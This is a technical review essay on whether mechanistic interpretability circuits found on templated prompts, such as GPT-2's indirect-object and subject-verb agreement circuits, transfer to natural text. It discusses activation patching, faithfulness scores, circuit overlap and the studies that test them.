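# Whether mechanisms found on templated and synthetic prompts transfer to natural text

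## Templated prompts, natural text and what counts as the same mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the internal parts that cause a behaviour and describing what each part does. They have worked out in some detail how a language model picks a pronoun, completes a range of years or makes a verb agree with its subject. Much of this work uses templated prompts, in which a program fills the slots in a fixed sentence frame with names, nouns or numbers. People use the same models on natural text such as letters, contracts and novels, where an explanation developed on templated prompts may or may not hold.

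*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates subject-verb agreement with two prompts, "The keys on the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". The prompts form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under study, here grammatical number, and so call for different answers. A sentence in a letter might begin "The keys to the summer house, which my aunt left with a neighbour after the flood and nobody has asked for since,". This sentence also needs "are", but twenty words separate the subject from its verb, every noun among them is singular, and the relative clause has verbs of its own. A model that correctly continues both this sentence and the first prompt may or may not use the same internal parts for each.

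### From "keys" to "are"

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for the next position, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, a transformer (the usual architecture) keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream through attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and blocks called MLPs, which transform the vector at a single position. Each part of the model therefore receives the sum of all earlier parts' outputs, so one can draw a connection, or edge, from every part to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 32,491 edges.

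The model predicts the verb at the last token, "cabinet", which is singular. To choose a plural verb, it has to move the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet". The circuit for this task is the set of heads, MLPs and connections that together perform it.

One way to look for the plural is to use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations (the values its parts produce as it runs). A researcher collects the vector at "cabinet" for many singular and plural prompts and trains the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the subject's number is present at that position, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the distinction between decodable and used information among its principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms,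 and it cites models that encode linguistic properties not needed for the task they learned.

Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model uses a part, because it removes the part's contribution and checks what breaks. The crude version replaces the part's output with zeros, while a gentler version replaces it with the part's average output over a set of prompts. For fragments like the cabinet pair, half of them singular and half plural, the average keeps what the fragments share (a verb is due soon) and removes grammatical number, which varies.

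Activation patching is more selective still. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lays out the steps. For the cabinet pair, the experimenter runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The keys on the cabinet" and replaces the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one head at the last token, with the saved one. The effect is measured by how far the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is" moves towards its value on the singular prompt. The experimenter repeats this for every part of interest. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the design as two prompts and three runs, with one unaltered run on each prompt and one patched run.

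Putting singular activations into the plural run tests whether a part is necessary for "are", while putting plural activations into the singular run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two heads each carry the plural and either one is enough. Overwriting one of them in the plural run changes nothing, so the researcher misses both, but inserting either into the singular run shows its effect. If the model instead needs both heads together, overwriting one in the plural run is the test that finds them. Redundancy causes particular trouble when the prompts change because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a model partly compensate for an ablated head, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A head can therefore look unimportant in the letter only because its backups work better there.

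Patching also cannot reveal the parts of a model that respond to what the two prompts have in common. A swap between "keys" and "key" can reveal only the parts that respond to number, not those that register that a noun phrase has ended and a verb should follow. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, write that the second prompt defines the task "to a large extent". Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results support claims about the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts that produced them.

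### What a template buys and what it costs

A template makes all of this easy. The right answer is known in advance, so a program can score thousands of prompts. The two prompts line up token by token, so a patch at the second position replaces a noun with a noun. Everything except one feature stays fixed, which lets a researcher attribute a change in output to that feature. Mueller and colleagues could generate 40,000 prompts for a single task this way, and they kept the prompts aligned by choosing only names that every model under test treats as one token.

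Each step is harder with natural text. One could still pair the sentence about the summer house with a version that changes "keys" to "key". But if the writer had begun with "These keys", or called them "they" a line later, those words would have to change too, and the two versions would differ in several features at once. The answer is also less definite, since "are", "have", "must" and "turned" all fit.

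Templates give up distributional realism, the resemblance between test prompts and the text a model processes in use. Their slots tend to be filled from short lists of common words, while real text contains many rare ones. Real sentences also vary in syntax and length, are often ambiguous, and often supply several cues to the same fact. For example, "these", "keys" and a later "them" all mark the plural, and a model could rely on any of them. Templates also give up scale. The cabinet prompt mentions two objects and no event, while a chapter of a novel may include dozens of people and things whose places and owners keep changing. A procedure that works for two of them may fail for twenty, or the model may use a different one.

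A more serious problem is that the subject is always the second token in prompts built like "The keys on the cabinet". On these prompts, a head that copies the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the second token behaves the same as a head that copies the number of the subject. Patching within this template can't tell the two apart. A letter that opened with "When we got there in March, the keys" could, because the subject comes later in the sentence.

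Researchers take some precautions against relying on too few templates. Hanna and colleagues drew 2,000 agreement sentences from a dataset with varied structures. The private test set in *MIB* uses names and objects that are absent from the public data, and its arithmetic questions come in six wordings. *MIB* also warns that repeatedly studying the same tasks may limit the field's progress to narrow distributions. These measures widen the range of sentence patterns, but none of them tests the circuit on text that someone wrote for another purpose.

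### Faithfulness, and how much it depends on the method

To say that a circuit survives a change of prompts, one needs a score for how well it accounts for the model. The usual one is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own. Hanna and colleagues compute it by running the model on the first prompt of a pair while feeding every edge outside the circuit its activation from the second prompt. Only the circuit still carries information about the first. Write b for the full model's output measure on the first prompt, b′ for its measure on the second, and m for the measure with only the circuit intact. Then

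faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output between the two prompts divided by the full model's change. Suppose the full model's probability of "are" minus its probability of "is" equals 0.5 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.3 on "The key on the cabinet", a change of 0.8. If the circuit alone goes from −0.3 to 0.3, its change is 0.6, and its faithfulness is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

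The score can exceed 1, although people read it as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, meaning the circuit alone separated the two readings about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. This happens when the parts outside the circuit normally work against the answer. A high score also does not mean that the circuit is the full mechanism. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists two further criteria, minimality (every part in the circuit is needed) and completeness (the circuit includes every part that the model uses). Completeness matters for transfer because a part that is inactive on the template may be important in the letter.

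The score also depends on the experimenter's choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and whether to intervene at every token or only some. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that agreed on all six. They also re-scored known circuits, including one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the name of an indirect object. The original method had given that circuit 87%, but other reasonable methods gave more than 100% or less than 0%. Ablating single connections at the specified tokens, which best matches what the circuit's discoverers claimed, gave a median well over 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then calculating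 the percentage. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Their example of a tiny hand-compiled transformer suggests that this is more than ordinary measurement noise. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with its activation from another input changes nothing, so the connection need not belong to the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, so the connection must be included. The weights and prompts are identical in both cases, yet there are two correct circuits because the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

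This complicates tests of transfer, because scores on templates and natural text are comparable only if both use the same ablation. The 87% came from averages that the researchers computed separately for each token position, but in natural text the tenth position, for example, holds a different kind of word each time. Testing the circuit on natural text therefore means changing the ablation as well as the prompts, and either change could lower the score. Re-scoring the circuit on the template with the new ablation first makes it possible to separate the two effects.

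### Overlap between circuits

A different approach is to find one circuit on the template and another on the new text, then measure their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts or edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, they have 150 distinct edges between them, so the index is 50 / 150 = 0.33. Published values can therefore look low even when the circuits have half their edges in common.

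Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap between circuits can be used as a proxy for faithfulness. They ran the circuit for each of several tasks in GPT-2 small on the prompts of the others. Overlap and cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86 when they counted parts), mostly because circuits with almost no overlap failed on each other's tasks and circuits with almost total overlap succeeded. At intermediate levels of overlap, the relation broke down. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a part overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached 0.2 on the category task. Overlap can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger and probably contained most of what was needed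 for the capitals task.

Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers six tasks and five models, found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks share most of their parts across both related and unrelated tasks, and that ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when rating prompts were reworded, part overlap with the original circuits stayed above 45% in every condition, while particular connections changed. This is compatible with one mechanism that tolerates rewording, but one might see roughly the same result if those parts serve nearly everything the model does. Only the overlap with unrelated tasks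 in the same models could distinguish these explanations.

### Four things "the same mechanism" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "the same mechanism" covers several claims, and each calls for different evidence.

| What is the same | What it would mean for the cabinet prompt and the letter | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The very heads that carry the plural in one also carry it in the other | Running the template's circuit on the letter; circuit overlap |
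| Role | Some head copies the subject's number to the verb's position in both, though perhaps a different head | Patching and inspecting heads separately on each |
| Algorithm | The model finds the grammatical subject and uses its number in both, rather than, say, the number of the second token | Prompts on which the rival procedures give different answers |
| Representation | "Plural" takes the same form in the activations, for instance the same direction | Applying a probe or a patch from one to the other |

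The components of a mechanism can change while their roles and the overall algorithm stay the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia models, an open suite with saved copies from many points in training. On the indirect-object task, particular heads took up a role and later lost it, and others replaced them. The overall procedure did not change, but someone who compared only lists of heads would have reported a new mechanism.

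Counting heads instead of listing them does not help much. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of parts that carries an answer. They replaced each candidate set's activations with those from another input and recorded how often the output changed to match that input. Among 30 small recurrent networks, all perfectly accurate on the same task, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random training seed needed either two or three heads on the indirect-object task. Some of this variation comes from the threshold for calling a set sufficient, though. In one language model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy held steady, which can happen when the best pair of heads falls just below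 the threshold.

Networks with nearly the same behaviour and architecture can use different algorithms. One example is *modular addition*, which wraps round as on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier work had found networks that solve it with a procedure called the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that structurally similar networks often use a qualitatively different procedure, the Pizza, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both procedures are approximate versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Both findings can be right, because whether two models use the same algorithm depends on the level of description, and at a coarse enough level any two models that solve the same task do.

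Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to measure whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They alter the parts of a model outside its circuit to produce variants that should still compute in the same way. Then they check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of the original model than to those of a second model. If they are no closer, the score, called congruity, is near 1. They calibrated it on 600 transformers that all detect permutations with at least 96% accuracy, using six hand-written procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures.

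One of their experiments compared GPT-2 labelling parts of speech in artificial prompts such as "tree:noun; run:verb" with GPT-2 predicting the next token in 100 sentences from a web corpus. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher where the next token was a full stop, a question mark or a closing bracket, and no different from the average for articles and prepositions. So the resemblance between the synthetic task and ordinary prediction depended on which token came next. This is evidence about representations, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the same heads in both tasks.

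### Trott's axes and external validity

The fullest discussion of what makes two circuits the same, Trott's (2025) *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, is about when a finding in one model applies to another, rather than whether it transfers from templated prompts to natural text. Trott proposes five ways circuits may correspond: the function they perform, their position in the model, when they develop in training, their relations to other parts, and their configuration in the space of weights or activations. Only a shared function is required, and the other four add confidence.

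He tested two of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random seeds each. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every model, after about two billion tokens of training, but their locations varied. He used a corpus of English stories of about a thousand words each, and the heads behaved very consistently from story to story. This is mildly encouraging for transfer to connected prose, but he notes two limits. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, and he measured where the heads attend, leaving their effect on the output for later work.

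Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so it means little to ask whether the third head of layer five does the same thing in two different models. Within one model, that head has the same weights whatever the prompt. An experiment can therefore refute the claim that a model uses the same components on two kinds of prompt. Requiring the same components is a stricter standard than Trott could apply when comparing models. He mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a further source of variation that would complicate matters.

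In another footnote, he mentions external validity, which is whether a result holds beyond the conditions of the experiment that produced it. His example is cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. A set of prompts is also a sample. A thousand prompts made by putting different nouns into one template cover many nouns but only one sentence structure, so no statistic computed over them can show how the model handles a second structure. Finding out takes a transfer test, in which the researcher applies the circuit, direction or activation found on one kind of prompt to another kind and measures its effect there, ideally in a series of steps from the template towards natural text.

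In arithmetic, models that solve problems in new wording mostly reuse the circuit they use for numerals. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in numerals with the same kind of problem in three verbal formats. Models almost always got the verbal version wrong when they did not engage the numeral circuit, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did.

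## Indirect object identification: one circuit tested on changed prompts

In indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, the model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which Miller and colleagues later re-scored. On 100,000 prompts made from templates, the model scored the correct name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the subject's, averaged 3.56.

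### How the circuit picks "Mary"

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Different heads carry out the steps at different tokens.

The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". There, duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads do the same thing less directly. A previous token head has already copied "John" one position forward, to "went", and the induction head at the second "John" uses that copy to find where the name first occurred.

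The remaining steps happen at the last token, "to". A head's attention is set by comparing a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend from "to" to the second "John" and use the information there about the repeat to change the name mover heads' queries, so that the name movers attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

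The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers. The researchers found the backups when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, which name is repeated and where it first stood. The researchers separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The results fit a simple sum,

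logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 if the information is the original and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. Patching in outputs from prompts with the two opening names swapped, which reverses only the position, took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

### What the templates hold fixed

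The prompts come from fifteen templates, with openings such as "While Mary and John were working at the store" or "Friends Mary and John found a drink". The names come from a list of 100 first names, and the places and objects from 20 common words, all single tokens. Each template has two name orders, called ABBA and BABA, where A is the answer and B is the repeated name. A prompt that opens with "Mary and John" and continues with "John gave" is ABBA, and one that opens with "John and Mary" and continues the same way is BABA.

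The fifteen templates offer more variety than a single sentence frame, but they all introduce exactly two people, join their names with "and", and stop at the word "to". They also don't rule out other procedures. For example, the last name before "to" is always the subject, so a model that avoided the most recent name would give the same answers as one that discarded the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with more text before the first name, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject constant. The logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the position information is relative and would still work if the sentence came late in a document.

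The ablation also depends on the templates. The researchers averaged each head's output over prompts that filled the same template with three unrelated names, but a sentence from a novel has no such template.

Wang and colleagues also used their account to design prompts that should confuse the model. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should mislead it. They inserted a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, placing it after the opening and before the part about the gift. The model preferred "John" on 23% of these prompts, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John.

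### Repeating the other name

That experiment measured only the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO for indirect object) add "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench".

The three-step procedure should fail on both. In DoubleIO each name occurs twice, so discarding the repeated names leaves no name to output. In TripleIO "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. If the circuit suppresses the name with the most repeats, as Nainani and colleagues interpret the procedure, it should answer "John". They tested 200 prompts of each type.

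| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Circuit as a share of model | Extended circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The model did worse on the new prompts but still gave the right name a higher logit on average. Nainani and colleagues report 89% for DoubleIO. This matches the average logit difference converted into a probability, so it is probably not the share of prompts the model got right. The circuit's performance barely dropped, and on TripleIO its logit difference was more than twice the model's.

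They traced this to the way researchers score circuits, and named the effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's only paths into the duplicate token heads start at the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model also detects the repeat of "Mary", but ablating everything outside the circuit removes that information before it can reach the S-inhibition heads. The experimenter's choice of paths therefore in effect determines which name the circuit suppresses. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

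Comparing the circuit with the full model exposed the problem. Checking only whether the circuit still got the right answer would have suggested near-perfect transfer.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They restored the paths from the later mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which added ten connections for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. These circuits reached 0.77 and 0.79 of the model's logit difference. Both keep all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, so node overlap is 100%, as the researchers report, and edge overlap is 92% for DoubleIO (110 of 120) and 85% for TripleIO (110 of 130).

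The overlap is partly a product of the method, because the new circuit was built by adding to the original one. Path patching, which patches one connection at a time, gives more independent support. On the new prompts, the original name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects. So there is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads when Mary's name is repeated.

The same experiments count against the three-step description. On DoubleIO prompts the S-inhibition heads receive a signal about each name, so something other than repetition must determine which one they suppress. Two of these heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still tends to answer correctly. Performance was also better when "Mary" came before "John" in the opening. Nainani and colleagues linked this to a previous token head, 2.2,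 that attends mainly to whichever name comes first, but they left it to later work to fully explain how the model selects between the names.

### Name order and wording

Name order matters on the original prompts too, although most scores for the circuit average over both orders. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare one prompt with a version that swapped the opening names. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. The resulting circuits agreed closely with the known one at the level of heads, but they reported "subtle mechanistic distinctions" between the two orders.

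Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined this on a larger scale by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no second prompt. It starts from the heads that directly raise the correct name's logit and works out why each of them attended where it did:

1. It splits the head's comparison of queries and keys into separate directions, using a standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition).
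2. It estimates how much each earlier part of the model contributed to the attention along each direction.
3. It removes the largest contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions join the circuit.
4. It repeats the process for the heads that made those contributions.

The output is a set of connections, each labelled with the direction along which it carries information. Franco and colleagues traced prompts in both name orders and all fifteen wordings, keeping only those the model completed correctly. They measured the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and grouped similar circuits.

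In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two clusters, one for ABBA and one for BABA, and wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into a larger number of small clusters according to wording. Varying only the opening phrase would therefore have revealed one mechanism in GPT-2 small and several in Pythia-160M.

To see how the clusters differed, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each. In GPT-2 small, the two circuits shared many signals, but name mover 9.9 received very different input in each. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name marked with that feature. On ABBA prompts, the answer is the first item in the pair, and head 9.9 relies on more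 general cues about parallel structure.

These labels are tentative. A language model wrote them from passages where each signal was strong, and only 63% of the sampled signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test for having a usable label. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Still, the difference between the orders fits the older patching result, in which S-inhibition outputs from a prompt in the other order were enough to make the model rank the wrong name above the right one.

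These clusters are consistent with the complete node overlap on DoubleIO because Nainani and colleagues counted heads and connections, whereas Franco and colleagues also distinguished the directions along which information travels. If head 9.9 copies a name in both orders but different cues determine which name it copies, the components are the same and the algorithm is at least partly different. Translated prompts gave similar results. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but often used language-specific signals. They clustered first by sentence template, then by language.

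The BABA mechanism also may not transfer to natural text. Its cue, "second item in a parallel pair", is useful only because every template introduces its people as a pair. In "John got to the store an hour after Mary, and John gave a drink to", the names come in the BABA order, but no "and" joins the names. The model may well answer "Mary" here, but it would have to use a different cue.

### Disagreements on the original prompts

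The circuit can also fail without any change to the template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* by looking at the circuit's worst cases instead of its average. They compared the model's full distribution over next tokens with the circuit's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They replaced activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt of the same form but with unrelated names. Across the million pairs formed from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 substitutes, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached a maximum of 14.64.

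In the worst pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". "Them" would have been a sensible ending for the substitute prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, so the substituted activations had evidently overridden the circuit.

The substitute in these pairs may mention a different place and object, which could make the test unfair, since earlier tests of the circuit kept both the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing them should do no harm, because the three-step procedure uses neither. They also ran the test with place and object matched. The average divergence dropped to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, and in the worst cases the circuit confidently repeated the subject, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". A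 circuit for completing ranges of years did much better under the same matched conditions, with a maximum of 0.60, so not every circuit does badly under this method.

The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some usually inactive parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This can't fully explain the failures, because four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. The dataset contained only eight objects, and the researchers expected worse results with unfamiliar ones.

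Later work on the model's mistakes supports the suspicion that objects matter. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected the 884 prompts out of 100,000 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name, and checked whether the circuit made the same errors. With mean ablation, the original circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors, so it gave the right name on most of the prompts the model got wrong. Three circuits found by automated methods matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. These mismatches barely affect an average score, because the model's errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

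Zhang and colleagues next restored omitted heads to the circuit at 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

They then examined the 137 errors that the extended circuit had newly reproduced. They replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the equivalent information from a prompt about a snack, which restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object given, such as a bone, can change how well the model suppresses the subject's name. The three-step procedure does not include this effect,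 and natural text contains far more than eight or twenty objects.

### The distance from natural text

None of these studies ran the circuit on natural text. DoubleIO, TripleIO, the translated prompts and the prompts on which the model made mistakes all come from templates. Two of the studies used natural text in a smaller way. Wang and colleagues examined one minor duplicate-detecting head on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and found that it attends to repeated tokens within a short range. Franco and colleagues used passages from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, to label their signals.

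A corpus test would need passages that name two people, repeat one of the names, and then end with the other. Many passages that otherwise qualify would not have a name in that final position. Even on the templates, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and its second choice after "Justin gave a kiss to" is "her". A writer might well choose "her" too, so the passages that end in a name would be a selected sample of those in which the model has to work out who is meant.

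## Subject-verb agreement: many circuits or one mechanism

Subject-verb agreement occurs in many English sentences and is far more common in natural text than a gift between two named people. Grammar alone determines that "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is".

Three studies looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because different templates activate different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies 18 neurons and one attention head that carry most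 of the agreement signal in one model, across several templates and in sentences from Wikipedia.

### Variation before anyone changes the template

Automated methods for finding circuits give variable results even on a fixed task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates how much each edge contributes to the output and keeps the edges with the largest scores. The circuit changed considerably when they drew new prompts from the same distribution, and could change dramatically when they paraphrased them. In a separate 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in tiny networks trained on logical functions and found that many different circuits reproduced the same network without error.

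So when two circuits differ, the model may have processed the prompts differently, but the method may also have picked two of several equally good answers. Wu and colleagues tried to remove some of the noise with a new scoring method, CEAP. For a pair such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table", the method moves the model's input from the plural prompt to the singular one in 200 small steps. An edge's score is

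score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

where aₖ is the activation on the edge at step k and gₖ is the sensitivity of the output to that activation. The output here is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation, so an edge can get credit for a change that happened while the output was insensitive to it.

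Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and using each method to find a circuit for each sample. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did.

### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues then applied CEAP to each of 1,000 agreement prompts to get one circuit per prompt. The prompts follow 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. The researchers chose a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average, then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

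In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, Wu and colleagues infer that nobody can collect all of its circuits. They also warn that intervening on a known circuit to change a model's behaviour may not work when a prompt uses unfamiliar wording.

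They report that circuits also depend on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, but the evidence there is weaker. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, missed the faithfulness target. For completing ranges of years, the "templates" share one wording and seem to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. Circuits for the digits 1 to 9 formed a continuum instead of separate clusters.

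Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way yet to tell which templates will share a circuit. But their fifteen agreement patterns differ in a way that could produce a split. In nine of them, such as "The senators from the towns", the noun that determines the verb comes early, so the model must move that noun's number to the last token. In the other six, such as "The teachers that the parent", the next verb agrees with the last noun, so the number is already at the last token and no attention head has to move it there. If the two groups divide along this line, the lack of overlap is unsurprising.

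### An intervention that seemed to backfire

Wu and colleagues report one transfer test, in which they took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent", one prompt of each kind. The circuits for the two prompts have 712 and 754 edges. Their Jaccard index is 0.126, which works out to 164 shared edges.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
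|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Each score is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. On the second prompt, the borrowed circuit switched the preference from the right verb forms to the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues say that the circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. In their own list of templates, however, "The teachers the parent" takes a singular verb, so "singular" and "plural" should be swapped in that description. The score changes sign either way.

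The negative score could mean that the borrowed circuit pushed the model the wrong way, or only that the circuit carried no relevant information. In this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the paired prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit with no relevant information would leave the model with that plural preference, and so with a negative score. To tell these cases apart, one would need the model's score on the paired prompt, which Wu and colleagues don't give.

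The result in the other direction complicates their argument, and they don't discuss it. The circuit from "The teachers the parent" scored 0.257 on the senators prompt, not far below the 0.336 of that prompt's own circuit. The score on the paired prompt is missing here too, but if the model correctly favors a singular verb after "The senator likes to watch television shows and", a circuit that shares few edges with the senators prompt's own circuit transferred fairly well.

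### Sparse models

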